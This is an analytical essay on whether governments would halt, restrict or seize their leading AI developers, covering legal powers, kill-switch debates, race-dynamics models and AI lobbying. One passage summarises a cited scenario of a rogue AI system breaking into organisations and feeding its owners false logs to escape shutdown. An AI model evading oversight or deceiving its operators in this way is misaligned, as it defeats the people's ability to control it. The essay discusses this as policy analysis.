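# Why governments hesitate to act against their own leading AI developer

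## What a government can switch off, and what could hold it back

Leading AI developers are the companies whose models are among the most capable. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba in China. To train a model, a developer runs many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model for users, known as serving, takes less computing and can be done in many more places. The chips sit in data centres, the largest of which draw as much electricity as a city.

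Governments have some control over each of these inputs. They can withhold chips, refuse a building permit or order a power line disconnected without understanding the software. It is much less clear whether a government would do this to its own most advanced company. That depends on politics as well as law and engineering.

### Chips, data centres, electricity and permits

The US Commerce Department decides which advanced chips may be exported, and it can act quickly. In August 2022 it sent Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, a letter that required a licence for certain sales to China and Russia with immediate effect, according to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memorandum from the legal research institute LawAI. But export rules don't stop Nvidia from delivering chips to customers within the United States. To block those deliveries, the government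 would need something like the allocations power in the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct materials and facilities towards national defence. LawAI found no use of that power since the end of the Cold War.

AI developers often use data centres that other companies own. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). It rents mostly from cloud companies. Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that it has committed at least $276.2 billion to three of them (Google $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion, Microsoft $44.9 billion) and must pay even if it leaves the capacity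 idle. An official who wanted to stop Anthropic's work could therefore go to Anthropic or to the firms that house it. That may change, because Anthropic also plans data centres of its own, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Google, which both develops models and rents out computing, already houses its own work.

Electricity comes from utilities and regional grid operators, and many sites add their own generators. Building and land permits come largely from states and localities. Local politics already shapes what gets built, and Jamison (2026), in *Power, Politics, and the Changing Geography of America’s Data Centers*, expects the 2026 elections to push projects out of some states and into others, with longer waits for power. These obstacles matter because contracted capacity is of little use until it has permits and a working power supply,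 a distinction an analyst draws in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. But a county that refuses a data centre mostly moves the project elsewhere and does not stop the developer.

Federal policy, by contrast, currently supports data-centre construction. President Trump's executive order on data-centre permitting (text reproduced by CustomsMobile) commits the federal government to easing its own rules and opening federal land for projects that add more than 100 megawatts of demand. *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi, 2026) describes two determinations that Trump issued under the Defense Production Act in April 2026, on grid equipment and on large energy projects. The government could in theory use the Act to ration a developer's inputs, but it is currently using it to help expand them.

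### Authority, ability and will

People who ask whether a government "could" shut down an AI developer may be asking about its legal authority, its practical ability or its political will. Legal authority is the right to give the order. Practical ability means that someone can carry out the order in time and stop the computation. Political will is the willingness of the people in charge to give the order.

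Public debate confuses the ability to shut AI down with the authority to do so. Trump has said of dangerous machines that "we" will "always have something to stop them", which is a claim about ability. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) quotes the remark but notes that strong AI systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull. The British government treated the same difficulty as a reason not to acquire authority. It rejected calls for a "last-resort power" to shut AI down, and the Cabinet Office explained that the country "cannot simply turn AI off", as Lloyd (2026) reports in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*.

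*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines whether US officials could cut power to an AI system they believed had escaped control, and concludes that "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law". Someone would first have to find the hardware. On-site backup power might then keep it running, as happened at data centres in two recent events when the grid connection failed. If private firms would not act voluntarily, the government would realistically have to go through the courts, which takes time.

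How widely this finding applies depends on its scenario, in which a mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for cyber operations and runs it on rented machines, where the original developer cannot switch it off. The system then breaks into a few hundred organisations and feeds its owners false logs. A government facing a well-known company at well-known addresses has an easier task, because it can order the company to act and the company will usually obey. When the Commerce Department told Anthropic in June 2026 to cut foreign access to its two newest models, Anthropic took them offline within hours. Most of a government's practical ability to switch off a model depends on this kind of obedience. The physical levers are most useful against a company that refuses, or as a threat that discourages refusal.

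A government's legal authority to act is harder to establish than its ability to do so, because nobody knows what a court will allow until it rules. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) groups the likely legal challenges under the First Amendment, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment, and concludes that effective regulation can survive them if lawmakers draft it carefully. Older statutes are a less certain basis for action. Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or seize certain electronic devices in a national emergency, and its wording might cover data centres, but no president has ever invoked it, according to LawAI. In May 2026 the legal publication Lawfare rejected the Communications Act as a basis for compulsory review of AI models and considered the Defense Production Act an unlikely one.

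In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who writes as a former technical employee of a frontier lab, assumes that a government will rewrite the law or invoke emergency powers when the stakes are high enough. Colgan and colleagues partly agree, allowing that officials might override legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency. If so, the law constrains a government most when a system is plainly dangerous but the country is not yet in crisis, which is also when a stop would be most useful.

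According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, Beijing can direct its companies through cybersecurity reviews, model registration, data rules, procurement and the allocation of computing power. Because Beijing has so much authority and ability to act, its inaction is stronger evidence of unwillingness than Washington's is.

### From one product to the whole company

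Actions against a developer differ enormously in severity, and a government's readiness for one says little about its readiness for another.

The mildest option is to withdraw a single product. The company keeps its staff, its chips and its other models, and customers can switch to another model. In the United States, an export-control letter can do this without any new law. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) judged the legal basis for the June order plausible, though he thought it far from clear that using a model remotely counts as an "export". Even so, days after the order, Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, described the government's power to shut the company down as a risk for investors. Withdrawal also leaves the model on the developer's servers.

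Halting a training run prevents a more capable model from being built. No customer loses a service, but the developer loses months of progress while its competitors continue. Training is easier to find than serving because it needs large, concentrated sites. However, the legal basis for halting it is weaker. LawAI describes a possible order under the Defense Production Act that would make unlicensed companies prioritize other work over dangerous models, but calls it unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely.

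Cutting power to a site stops everything there, including other tenants' work. Colgan and colleagues place it last of six steps for dealing with a runaway system, after monitoring, revoking the system's credentials, a shutdown by the developer, a shutdown by the data-centre operator and a forced disconnection from the network. Private companies would carry out nearly all of the earlier steps, so a government would cut the power only if firms would not cooperate or there was no time left for those steps.

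The most extreme steps a state can take are to close the company or seize it. For anyone worried about danger, the two are very different, because a seized company can keep training models under new management. A takeover in the United States would raise questions of compensation, intellectual property and constitutional law, which The Cairo Review describes as difficult to settle quickly. A takeover might also destroy what the state wanted. jhallard points out that the government can take over a working data centre within weeks but cannot make researchers stay, and imagines it ending up in control of a company no longer at the frontier.

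### What counts as reluctance

Reluctance means failing to act, acting late or acting weakly when legal authority and practical ability are both present. The word carries no blame. A minister who thinks a model dangerous, but fears a rival state's lead more, is reluctant in this sense and may even be right. A government that honestly judges the danger to be small is not reluctant at all. The trouble is that "the danger is small" is also the easiest thing for a reluctant government to say, so the judgement has to be checked against conduct. Several kinds of evidence would help:

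- A law or published policy set a condition for action, the condition came about, and officials did nothing.
- Internal records or later testimony show that officials thought the danger serious and put the decision off.
- Similar conduct by a smaller or foreign company drew a quick response.
- The delay was longer than the tool required. An export-control letter takes effect at once, so procedure cannot explain a wait of several months.
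- Officials chose a milder step than their own experts had asked for.

None of these is conclusive alone, and governments sometimes act in ways that an outsider counting formal orders would miss. Officials can privately ask a company to delay a model, and the company may agree without a public order because it knows they could use legal powers. The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives already believe the US government expects early access to new models and consultation before major launches.

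A government that declines to give itself the authority is a harder case. Alex Sobel's amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would allow regulations empowering a minister to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems running in them, in an emergency. Scroxton (2026), in *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*, reports that two members of Congress introduced a bill in July 2026 to let the government shut down rogue models. Refusing such powers falls outside the strict definition, since the government has no existing authority that it is failing to use. It still looks like reluctance if the government itself calls the danger serious and its reasons for refusing are poor. Some reasons are sound. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that the proposals leave unclear who decides, what would be shut down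 and when. The American findings on power cuts also give some support to the Cabinet Office's doubt about ability, although they could equally justify building the missing ability.

### Two expectations about how states behave

Many people expect a state to tolerate almost anything from a company it depends on. Seth Herd (2025), in *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, reports talking to many people in AI alignment who are certain that government will not intervene in time to matter. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.) jhallard expects governments to be coercive, but describes a "bailout trap" that would lead them to hold back. Anthropic's backers and suppliers are among the companies propping up American growth, so if government pressure weakened Anthropic, the government might have to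 guarantee the company's debts. Past restraint with emergency powers is also consistent with the expectation of tolerance. LawAI notes that during the COVID-19 pandemic, the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act to speed up production but never invoked the act's allocations power.

Herd expects the opposite, that governments will want to control AI to the extent that they believe in its power. National-security officials will see what is coming before elected politicians do, and they can already use existing laws on military technology to threaten a company. The precedents are nuclear weapons, missiles and cryptography. Herd judges that control slowed the spread of nuclear weapons dramatically and of missiles moderately, but failed with cryptography. Cryptography is the most difficult case for the argument, because private people can write and copy encryption software, as they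 can an AI model, and American courts struck down export rules against publishing it in the 1990s. But Herd's prediction is about what states will attempt, and the record supports it, since states tried to control all three technologies.

The Cairo Review predicts that US government control will increase gradually. The government would first demand information, then a say over particular models, then priority access and classified work inside the companies, with seizure reserved for a crisis. The Review lists four things that could speed this up: a model that crosses a recognised danger threshold, a major advance that officials learn about too late, military dependence on the models, and a Chinese breakthrough or similar shock. It expects the Chinese government to keep steering its own AI companies, because a blunt takeover could drive away the engineers they need to make progress.

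These expectations conflict less than they seem to, because wanting to control a company is different from wanting to stop it. Early in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out because the company refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government was asserting control because it wanted to use the technology more. A government could gain more control over a developer every year and also become less willing to halt its work, since the work would by then be partly the government's own. The two expectations can be distinguished only in cases where the developer's own models are the danger and stopping them would deprive the government of something it values.

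### The forces at work

Several forces could hold back a government that has both the legal power and the means to act. The most openly stated is fear of a rival. If leaders care about relative gains, meaning how their state does compared with its competitor, a pause that makes everyone safer can still look like a defeat, and describing AI development as a race makes every restriction look like one. Companies and their investors lobby and fund election campaigns, often using the same argument. The state may also shield a developer as a national champion, a company that stands for the country's economic or strategic position. Officials may fall into forbearance, the habit of not acting even when the legal grounds are met, as bank supervisors have done with large banks that seemed too big to fail. A company can also have structural power, which is influence that comes from the state's need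 for the company's investment, jobs and taxes and doesn't depend on lobbying.

Other forces push governments towards action. A focusing event, which is a sudden and visible harm, can move an issue up the political agenda within days. An AI accident that reveals a danger while there is still time to respond would be a warning shot. A government can also pre-commit to a rule that requires action once a stated condition is met, so that officials who would rather wait have to break the rule.

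## The fear that a rival will pull ahead

A government that fears a rival may refuse to halt its leading AI developer even when it believes a halt would make its own country safer, because the rival would share the safety, give up nothing and have time to catch up. Political scientists debated how often to expect this kind of refusal decades ago, mostly in trade and arms control.

### Relative gains

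The best-known account comes from Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*. No world government protects states from one another, so each has to consider that today's partner may be tomorrow's enemy. It therefore watches what the partner gains as well as what it gains itself. Grieco wrote the value of an agreement to a state as

U = V − k(W − V)

Here U is the overall value to the state (utility, in economics), V is the state's own gain, W is the partner's gain, and k measures how much the state minds a gap between the two. A state with a k of zero would care only about its own gain. Grieco thought that k is always above zero, even between allies, and that it rises when a state is in decline or when the partner could easily turn its gains into military strength. By his reasoning, k should be high for the United States and China in AI.

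Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, applied the formula to an agreement that brings one state 25 and its partner 60. When k is 0.7, the agreement is worth 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, to the first state, which narrowly accepts. When k is 0.72, the value falls to −0.2, and the state refuses a gain of 25 because its partner would gain 35 more. Lieshout pointed out that the formula is milder than the rule Grieco states in words, under which a state refuses whenever its partner gains more.

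Lieshout's other objection, which matters more for AI, is that Grieco left out what happens if there is no agreement. A state may hate that an ally gains more from an alliance, but it will still sign if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. By the same reasoning, a government that expects an uncontrolled race to end in disaster should be willing to accept a pause even if a rival gains more from it.

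Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that the fear of a rival gaining more blocks agreements between two states. The fear weakens when more states are involved, because a state that refuses a deal also falls behind all those that accept it. It also matters much less if the situation isn't a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. The leading AI developers are nearly all in two countries, so the effect of having more states offers little reassurance. It is harder to say whether AI is a prisoner's dilemma.

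Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, argued that states worry about relative gains because of the constraints they face, not because they have a fixed taste for beating others. Miller (2024), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, presents Powell's argument as a warning against confusing cause and effect, because a state's level of worry about relative gains has to be explained by how exposed it is to attack. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument and that Powell had missed other reasons for states to be sensitive to gaps in gains. Snidal replied with a further proof that the concern weakens as the number of states grows.

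Powell's version is the most useful for AI because it leaves something to investigate. Officials who refuse to halt a developer because of China are making a claim about what China could do with a lead. Their fear is reasonable if China could turn that lead into military dominance, but much less so if it would only mean somewhat better software for a year.

### When a halt pays

Grieco's formula is about agreements, but a government deciding whether to stop its own developer may have no agreement, leaving the rival free to carry on. A small calculation, using only illustrative numbers, shows how much danger such a government would accept.

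Suppose the government assigns a value of 100 to its own developer building the decisive system first and keeping control of it. It assigns 100 − g to the rival doing the same, so g measures how much worse the government considers coming second. A catastrophe is worth 0, whoever causes it. The home project ends in catastrophe with probability p, and the rival's with probability q.

If the government lets the work continue, and its developer wins, it can expect 100 × (1 − p). If it halts the work and thereby hands over the lead, it can expect (1 − q) × (100 − g). The halt pays only when

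p > 1 − (1 − q)(1 − g/100)

If q = 0.2 and the loss from coming second is g = 40, halting is worth 0.8 × 60 = 48, so it is the better choice only if the home project is more than 52% likely to end in catastrophe. With these values, a government could think its own company had an even chance of causing a catastrophe and still let it continue. If g is only 10, halting is worth 72 and the threshold drops to 28%.

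| Risk of the rival's project (q) | Coming second costs 10 | Coming second costs 40 | Coming second costs 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 46% | 82% |
| 20% | 28% | 52% | 84% |
| 50% | 55% | 70% | 90% |

Each cell gives the level of risk at home above which halting the domestic project is the better choice. The threshold rises with the rival's recklessness, so a government that thinks badly of its rival's safety work has a reason to tolerate more danger at home. The threshold depends even more on how bad it would be to come second, which is the input officials know least about. Anyone who persuades a government that a Chinese win would be ruinous raises the threshold without addressing how dangerous the American project is, which is partly why the argument appeals to companies and politicians who oppose restrictions.

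If a country loses nothing by coming second, the threshold for halting its leading developer is q, the risk from the project that would take the lead instead. The United States would be close to this case if it stopped Anthropic while OpenAI and Google carried on, because the new leader would likely be another American company and the country would lose little to China. The halt would then be worthwhile whenever Anthropic's project was more dangerous than its replacement. Fear of a rival state is therefore a much better argument against halting all American developers than against halting one. But if every developer uses similar methods, halting one may do little good because the replacement could be about as dangerous.

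### A pause shorter than the lead

The calculation so far assumes that a halt gives up the lead permanently, but a pause doesn't have to. If the home developer is far enough ahead to stop for a while, fix what is wrong and resume still in the lead, the rival never wins, and q and g drop out of the comparison. The government then only has to compare the risk before the pause with the risk after it.

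Suppose p is 30%, well below the 52% threshold, so a permanent halt is worse than continuing. Suppose also that a pause for testing and repair would lower the risk to 20%. Continuing is worth 70. If we ignore any losses from the delay itself, pausing is worth 80 if the lead survives and 48, as before, if it doesn't. Pausing is then the better choice as long as the chance of losing the lead is below about 31%.

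A government can therefore be right to refuse a permanent halt but wrong to refuse a short pause, even if its beliefs about its rival are the same in both cases. A short pause is only worthwhile if it makes the system safer. If nobody knows how to do that, or the time is spent waiting for officials to decide, the risk stays at 30% and the government gets nothing in return for any chance of losing its lead.

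### Racing models

In practice a government also chooses how careful to be while the work goes on, and its rival responds. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

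A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if another team succeeds. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity. Like g, it measures how much a team loses by coming second, and a g of 40 corresponds to an e of 0.4. They looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team can do better by changing only its own.

When every team can see every other team's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between teams, e, up to a maximum of 1. The leader cuts corners only until the runner-up has no reason to cut more. With e at 0.4, a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.25 and has a 75% chance of causing a disaster, while a leader that is 0.4 ahead takes every precaution. Here too, a larger lead allows more caution, and lower enmity allows more caution with the same lead.

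In the model, information about capabilities raises the risk of disaster. For two teams with e at 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, and about 67% if everyone knows everyone's. A leader that knows a competitor is close behind has a reason to hurry. Public rankings that show American and Chinese AI models nearly level provide this kind of information. Secrecy, however, makes agreements harder to reach and check.

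Extra teams also usually make the race more dangerous, because when only one team can win, each is more likely to have a rival close behind it. Snidal, by contrast, described bargaining between states, where extra states made cooperation easier because a state dealing with many others worries less about what any one of them gains.

Armstrong and colleagues let teams choose how careful to be, but don't let them stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives two states a choice between racing and pausing to make the system as safe as possible. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −C, where C can be much larger than 1. In the calculation above, by contrast, losing to the rival can be as bad as a catastrophe and is at most 100 points better.

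The formulas give thresholds for two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about what it takes to build the system. Each state prefers to pause if the other does once C is above about 1.6, but neither will pause while the other races unless C is above about 8.9. Between those values, the states may both pause or both race, depending on what each expects the other to do.

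A state with a lead is much more willing to pause. If its advantage is 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 that a state gains by racing, it will pause on its own once C is above about 1.4. The state behind will keep racing against a paused leader unless C is above about 3.6, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. Greater uncertainty about how to build the system also favours pausing. Doubling that uncertainty lowers the threshold for pausing alone in an even contest from 8.9 to about 2.2.

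Anyone who takes the possibility of human extinction seriously would probably put C far above all these numbers, so it is odd that no government has paused. Roussel and colleagues answer that governments act on the value of C they perceive, and that this value is rising. Their evidence is open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and the founding of AI safety institutes. These show more concern, but none involved a state giving up capability. Roussel and colleagues also treat each state as a single actor, though they acknowledge that elections can reward short-term decisions that go against a country's long-term interest.

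### Does the race defeat itself?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) challenge the race argument by starting from its own premises and examining what else follows from them. These premises are that artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at almost every mental task) would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival.

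Racing to build superintelligence makes war more likely. If superintelligence could disable a nuclear deterrent, China or Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence and might attack data centres or chip factories before the work was finished. A racing state could avoid this only if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, which contradicts the premise that states are well informed; if it kept the project secret, which is implausible at the scale required; or if its rivals thought they could win the race themselves, in which case its victory is far from assured.

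Racing a rival also raises the risk of losing control of the AI. A system that could defeat a great power's armed forces could also defeat its owner's. A first mover would get a decisive advantage only if capability rose too fast for others to keep up, and control is hardest when capability rises that fast. Even a controlled system would give the people in charge of it enormous power at home, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that American democracy would survive that.

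Katzke and Futerman's argument implies that g and p in the threshold calculation rise together. An official can't assume a very large loss from coming second, which requires the winner to gain a sudden and overwhelming advantage, while assuming that the home project carries only a modest risk. A win also isn't worth the full 100 if it ends constitutional government. This is a good argument against the strong version of the race view. It is weaker against an official who expects a useful but not decisive advantage, because that official doesn't accept its premises. Katzke and Futerman themselves distinguish a race to superintelligence from the more common American aim of staying generally ahead in technology.

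"The Manhattan Trap" concludes that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because each state would prefer mutual restraint and races only because it expects the other to race. If so, the remedy is for each side to verify that the other has stopped. The paper argues that this is feasible because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and would not be integrated into the economy. Those assumptions fit poorly with the most capable models of 2026, which come from commercial companies that sell them to the public and train them in data centres that also do other work. Inspectors would have to distinguish a forbidden training run from an ordinary one.

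Rivals also don't trust each other to slow down. In September 2026, the heads of American AI companies called for a slowdown. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua told the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, that "No company will actually slow down" and that the firms only wanted others to stop (Qi 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). A state newspaper chooses which experts to quote, so his view can't be taken as representative of Chinese opinion. But if Chinese officials agree with him, an American proposal to pause would look to them like a trick to preserve the American lead.

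In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect that a state would sabotage a rival's unchecked bid for dominance, by cyberattack or in the extreme case by striking data centres. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Experts disagree about whether such threats would deter anyone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites several responses, including one in which David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sets out what would have to change for the scheme to meet the conditions for deterrence.

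The threat of a rival's sabotage strengthens the case for a halt if it could escalate to war. If carrying on also brings a 20% chance of a war as bad as the catastrophe, and halting removes that chance, the threshold falls from 52% to 40%. If sabotage merely gives the rival the lead, the threshold stays at 52%, because the government ends up where a halt would have left it. Being able to sabotage a rival could also make a pause safer, since a government that is confident of disrupting the rival's project has less to fear from stopping its own.

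### How large the American lead is

How long a pause could last depends on how far ahead the United States is, and in late 2026 its lead in models looks small. Qi quotes the 2026 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, which put the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%. Models from the two countries have traded places at the top of various rankings since early 2025. Qi also quotes JPMorgan's judgment that open-weight models (which anyone can download) such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had come close to the American frontier in the summer of 2026, though the US still led in capability. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the big AI companies, goes further in *China has all but caught up*, calling Kimi K3 "largely on a par with the best American models".

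These sources are not impartial. The *Global Times* tends to report that China is catching up, and Marcus has argued since 2023 that no AI company has a lasting technical advantage. Benchmark gaps also shrink when the best models approach full marks, and public rankings leave out stronger models that leading laboratories have built but not released. The true American lead is therefore probably larger than 2.7% suggests, but it is more likely to be months than years.

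None of these judgements measures computing power, which affects how long a lead lasts more than who holds it today. A country with more chips can make up lost time after a pause by running more experiments and larger training runs. It can also slow its rival in the meantime by refusing to sell it chips. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for both a slowdown and tighter controls on chip exports to China, which makes sense if he thinks a shortage of chips holds Chinese developers back. But JPMorgan notes that the new Chinese models are much cheaper to run, so China can serve more users with the chips it has.

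How long a lead survives a pause depends on its size and the rival's pace. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the American lead is six months. If Chinese developers move at the pace the Americans had before the pause, the lead lasts six months. If chip controls hold them to half that pace, it lasts a year. If they move at one and a half times the earlier American pace, it lasts four months.

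The pause could itself slow the developers trying to catch up. Amodei also wants action against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. To the extent that Chinese progress relies on distillation, Chinese developers would have less to learn from if the leader stopped releasing better models.

With a lead of some months, the United States could probably pause AI development for several weeks, and perhaps a few months, without falling behind. That is enough time to test a suspect model, repair a known fault or investigate an accident, but probably not enough to solve the general problem of controlling systems more capable than people. Withdrawing a single product would use up even less of the lead. Fear of China is a poor reason to refuse measures like these, even for an official who would refuse an open-ended national halt because of it.

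People draw opposite lessons from a small lead. Marcus concludes that since neither country is going to win, the United States should give up trying and help make AI a global public good. If a few months make little lasting difference, he has a point, because coming second would do little harm and it would take little to justify halting. But if AI begins to speed up its own development, a few months could grow into a gap that the loser never closes. Coming second would then do great harm, and by Katzke and Futerman's argument, the danger of losing control would also be very high. A government that believes this has its strongest reasons both to fear a pause and to want one.

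## Lobbying, campaign money and the argument from China

Much of what American officials hear about the Chinese threat comes from companies that stand to gain or lose from the government's response. These companies have cited China both to oppose safety rules and to ask for subsidies, military contracts and limits on chip exports. The argument has led to plenty of government action, but little of it has restricted what American developers build.

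### How the race entered American politics

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race back to that plan and describes how companies used those fears. In an early example from the same year, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

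Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), warned the Senate in 2018 that if the US restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, it would fall behind Chinese competitors working under different rules. He was testifying about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained data on millions of Facebook users.

By 2024 companies were using the same argument against laws on AI itself. California's SB 1047 would have made developers test their most powerful models for safety before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 the American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, ran advertisements about the race with China, and its head argued that a patchwork of state laws would help China surge ahead. In its advice to the Trump administration on the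 AI Action Plan that year, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited the race as a reason to speed up data-centre construction, buy more AI for government and loosen copyright limits on training data.

Other companies cited the race with China to argue for a stronger state. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget and won large contracts. Amodei of Anthropic cited the race to argue for tighter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia called such controls misguided and argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each company's position suited its business. The controls limit Nvidia's sales, but Anthropic doesn't sell chips, and the controls hold back its Chinese competitors.

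Transformer also questions whether China is in the race that Americans describe. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through the economy and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, as a national AGI project would require. This weakens the claim that Beijing is racing to build a decisive weapon, but it doesn't show that an American pause would be safe. Several Chinese companies say they are pursuing AGI, and they could overtake a paused American developer without any state plan.

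Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also paid for think-tank work that helped shape the Biden administration's chip controls. The article discloses this and includes the foundation's grantees among those who promoted the race. This makes it more credible than an article that blamed only the opponents of regulation.

### What the companies spend on lobbying

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. That was 61% more than a year earlier. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

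The older technology companies still spend more on lobbying than the AI developers. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). In the first half of the year, Google spent around $6.5 million and Microsoft around $5 million, about the same as in previous years. Anthropic's spending nearly tripled to $3.53 million and OpenAI's nearly doubled to $2.22 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report.

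These are small sums for such companies. Anthropic's lobbying bill for those six months was less than 1% of what it spent on property and equipment. But federal lobbying reports understate companies' efforts to influence policy, because they leave out most advertising and election spending, and trade associations report separately. Together, 11 technology, social media and AI companies and the associations spent $20 million on lobbying in the first quarter, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026).

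### The 2026 midterm elections

Much larger sums went into the November 2026 congressional elections through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to figures from the tracker Tech Influence Watch cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

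Leading the Future, the network that wants lighter regulation, began in August 2025 with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. The network wants a single national law that would override state AI laws, and it set out to punish state politicians who push for state AI laws, as Stan (2026) describes in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*.

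Its main opponent, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit in the Public First network, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). Anthropic stipulated that its donations could not be spent on elections, but Amodei personally gave the network $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, tried to make taking the industry's money a political liability for candidates.

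| Network | Main sources of money | Results in November |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Lost competitive races in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina; won safe seats and one close race in Florida |
| Public First | Amodei and Anthropic researchers; Anthropic funds its nonprofit | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | All ten candidates they opposed lost |

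Groups favouring stronger rules or opposing the industry spent more on elections than groups favouring lighter rules, according to Gage's count, which comes from a different tracker. Of the $72.3 million counted, the first group spent $44.4 million and the second $27.9 million. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but that is not true of the election spending Gage counted.

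The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

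In the general election, two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and won by about four points. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Party explains these results better than AI policy does, so they are not a public verdict on AI regulation. Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans. Public First supported candidates in both parties who shared its aims, but mainly the Democrats among them won. In Florida's 25th district, the Democrat won with Leading the Future's backing, even though Public First backed the Republican with more than three times as much money.

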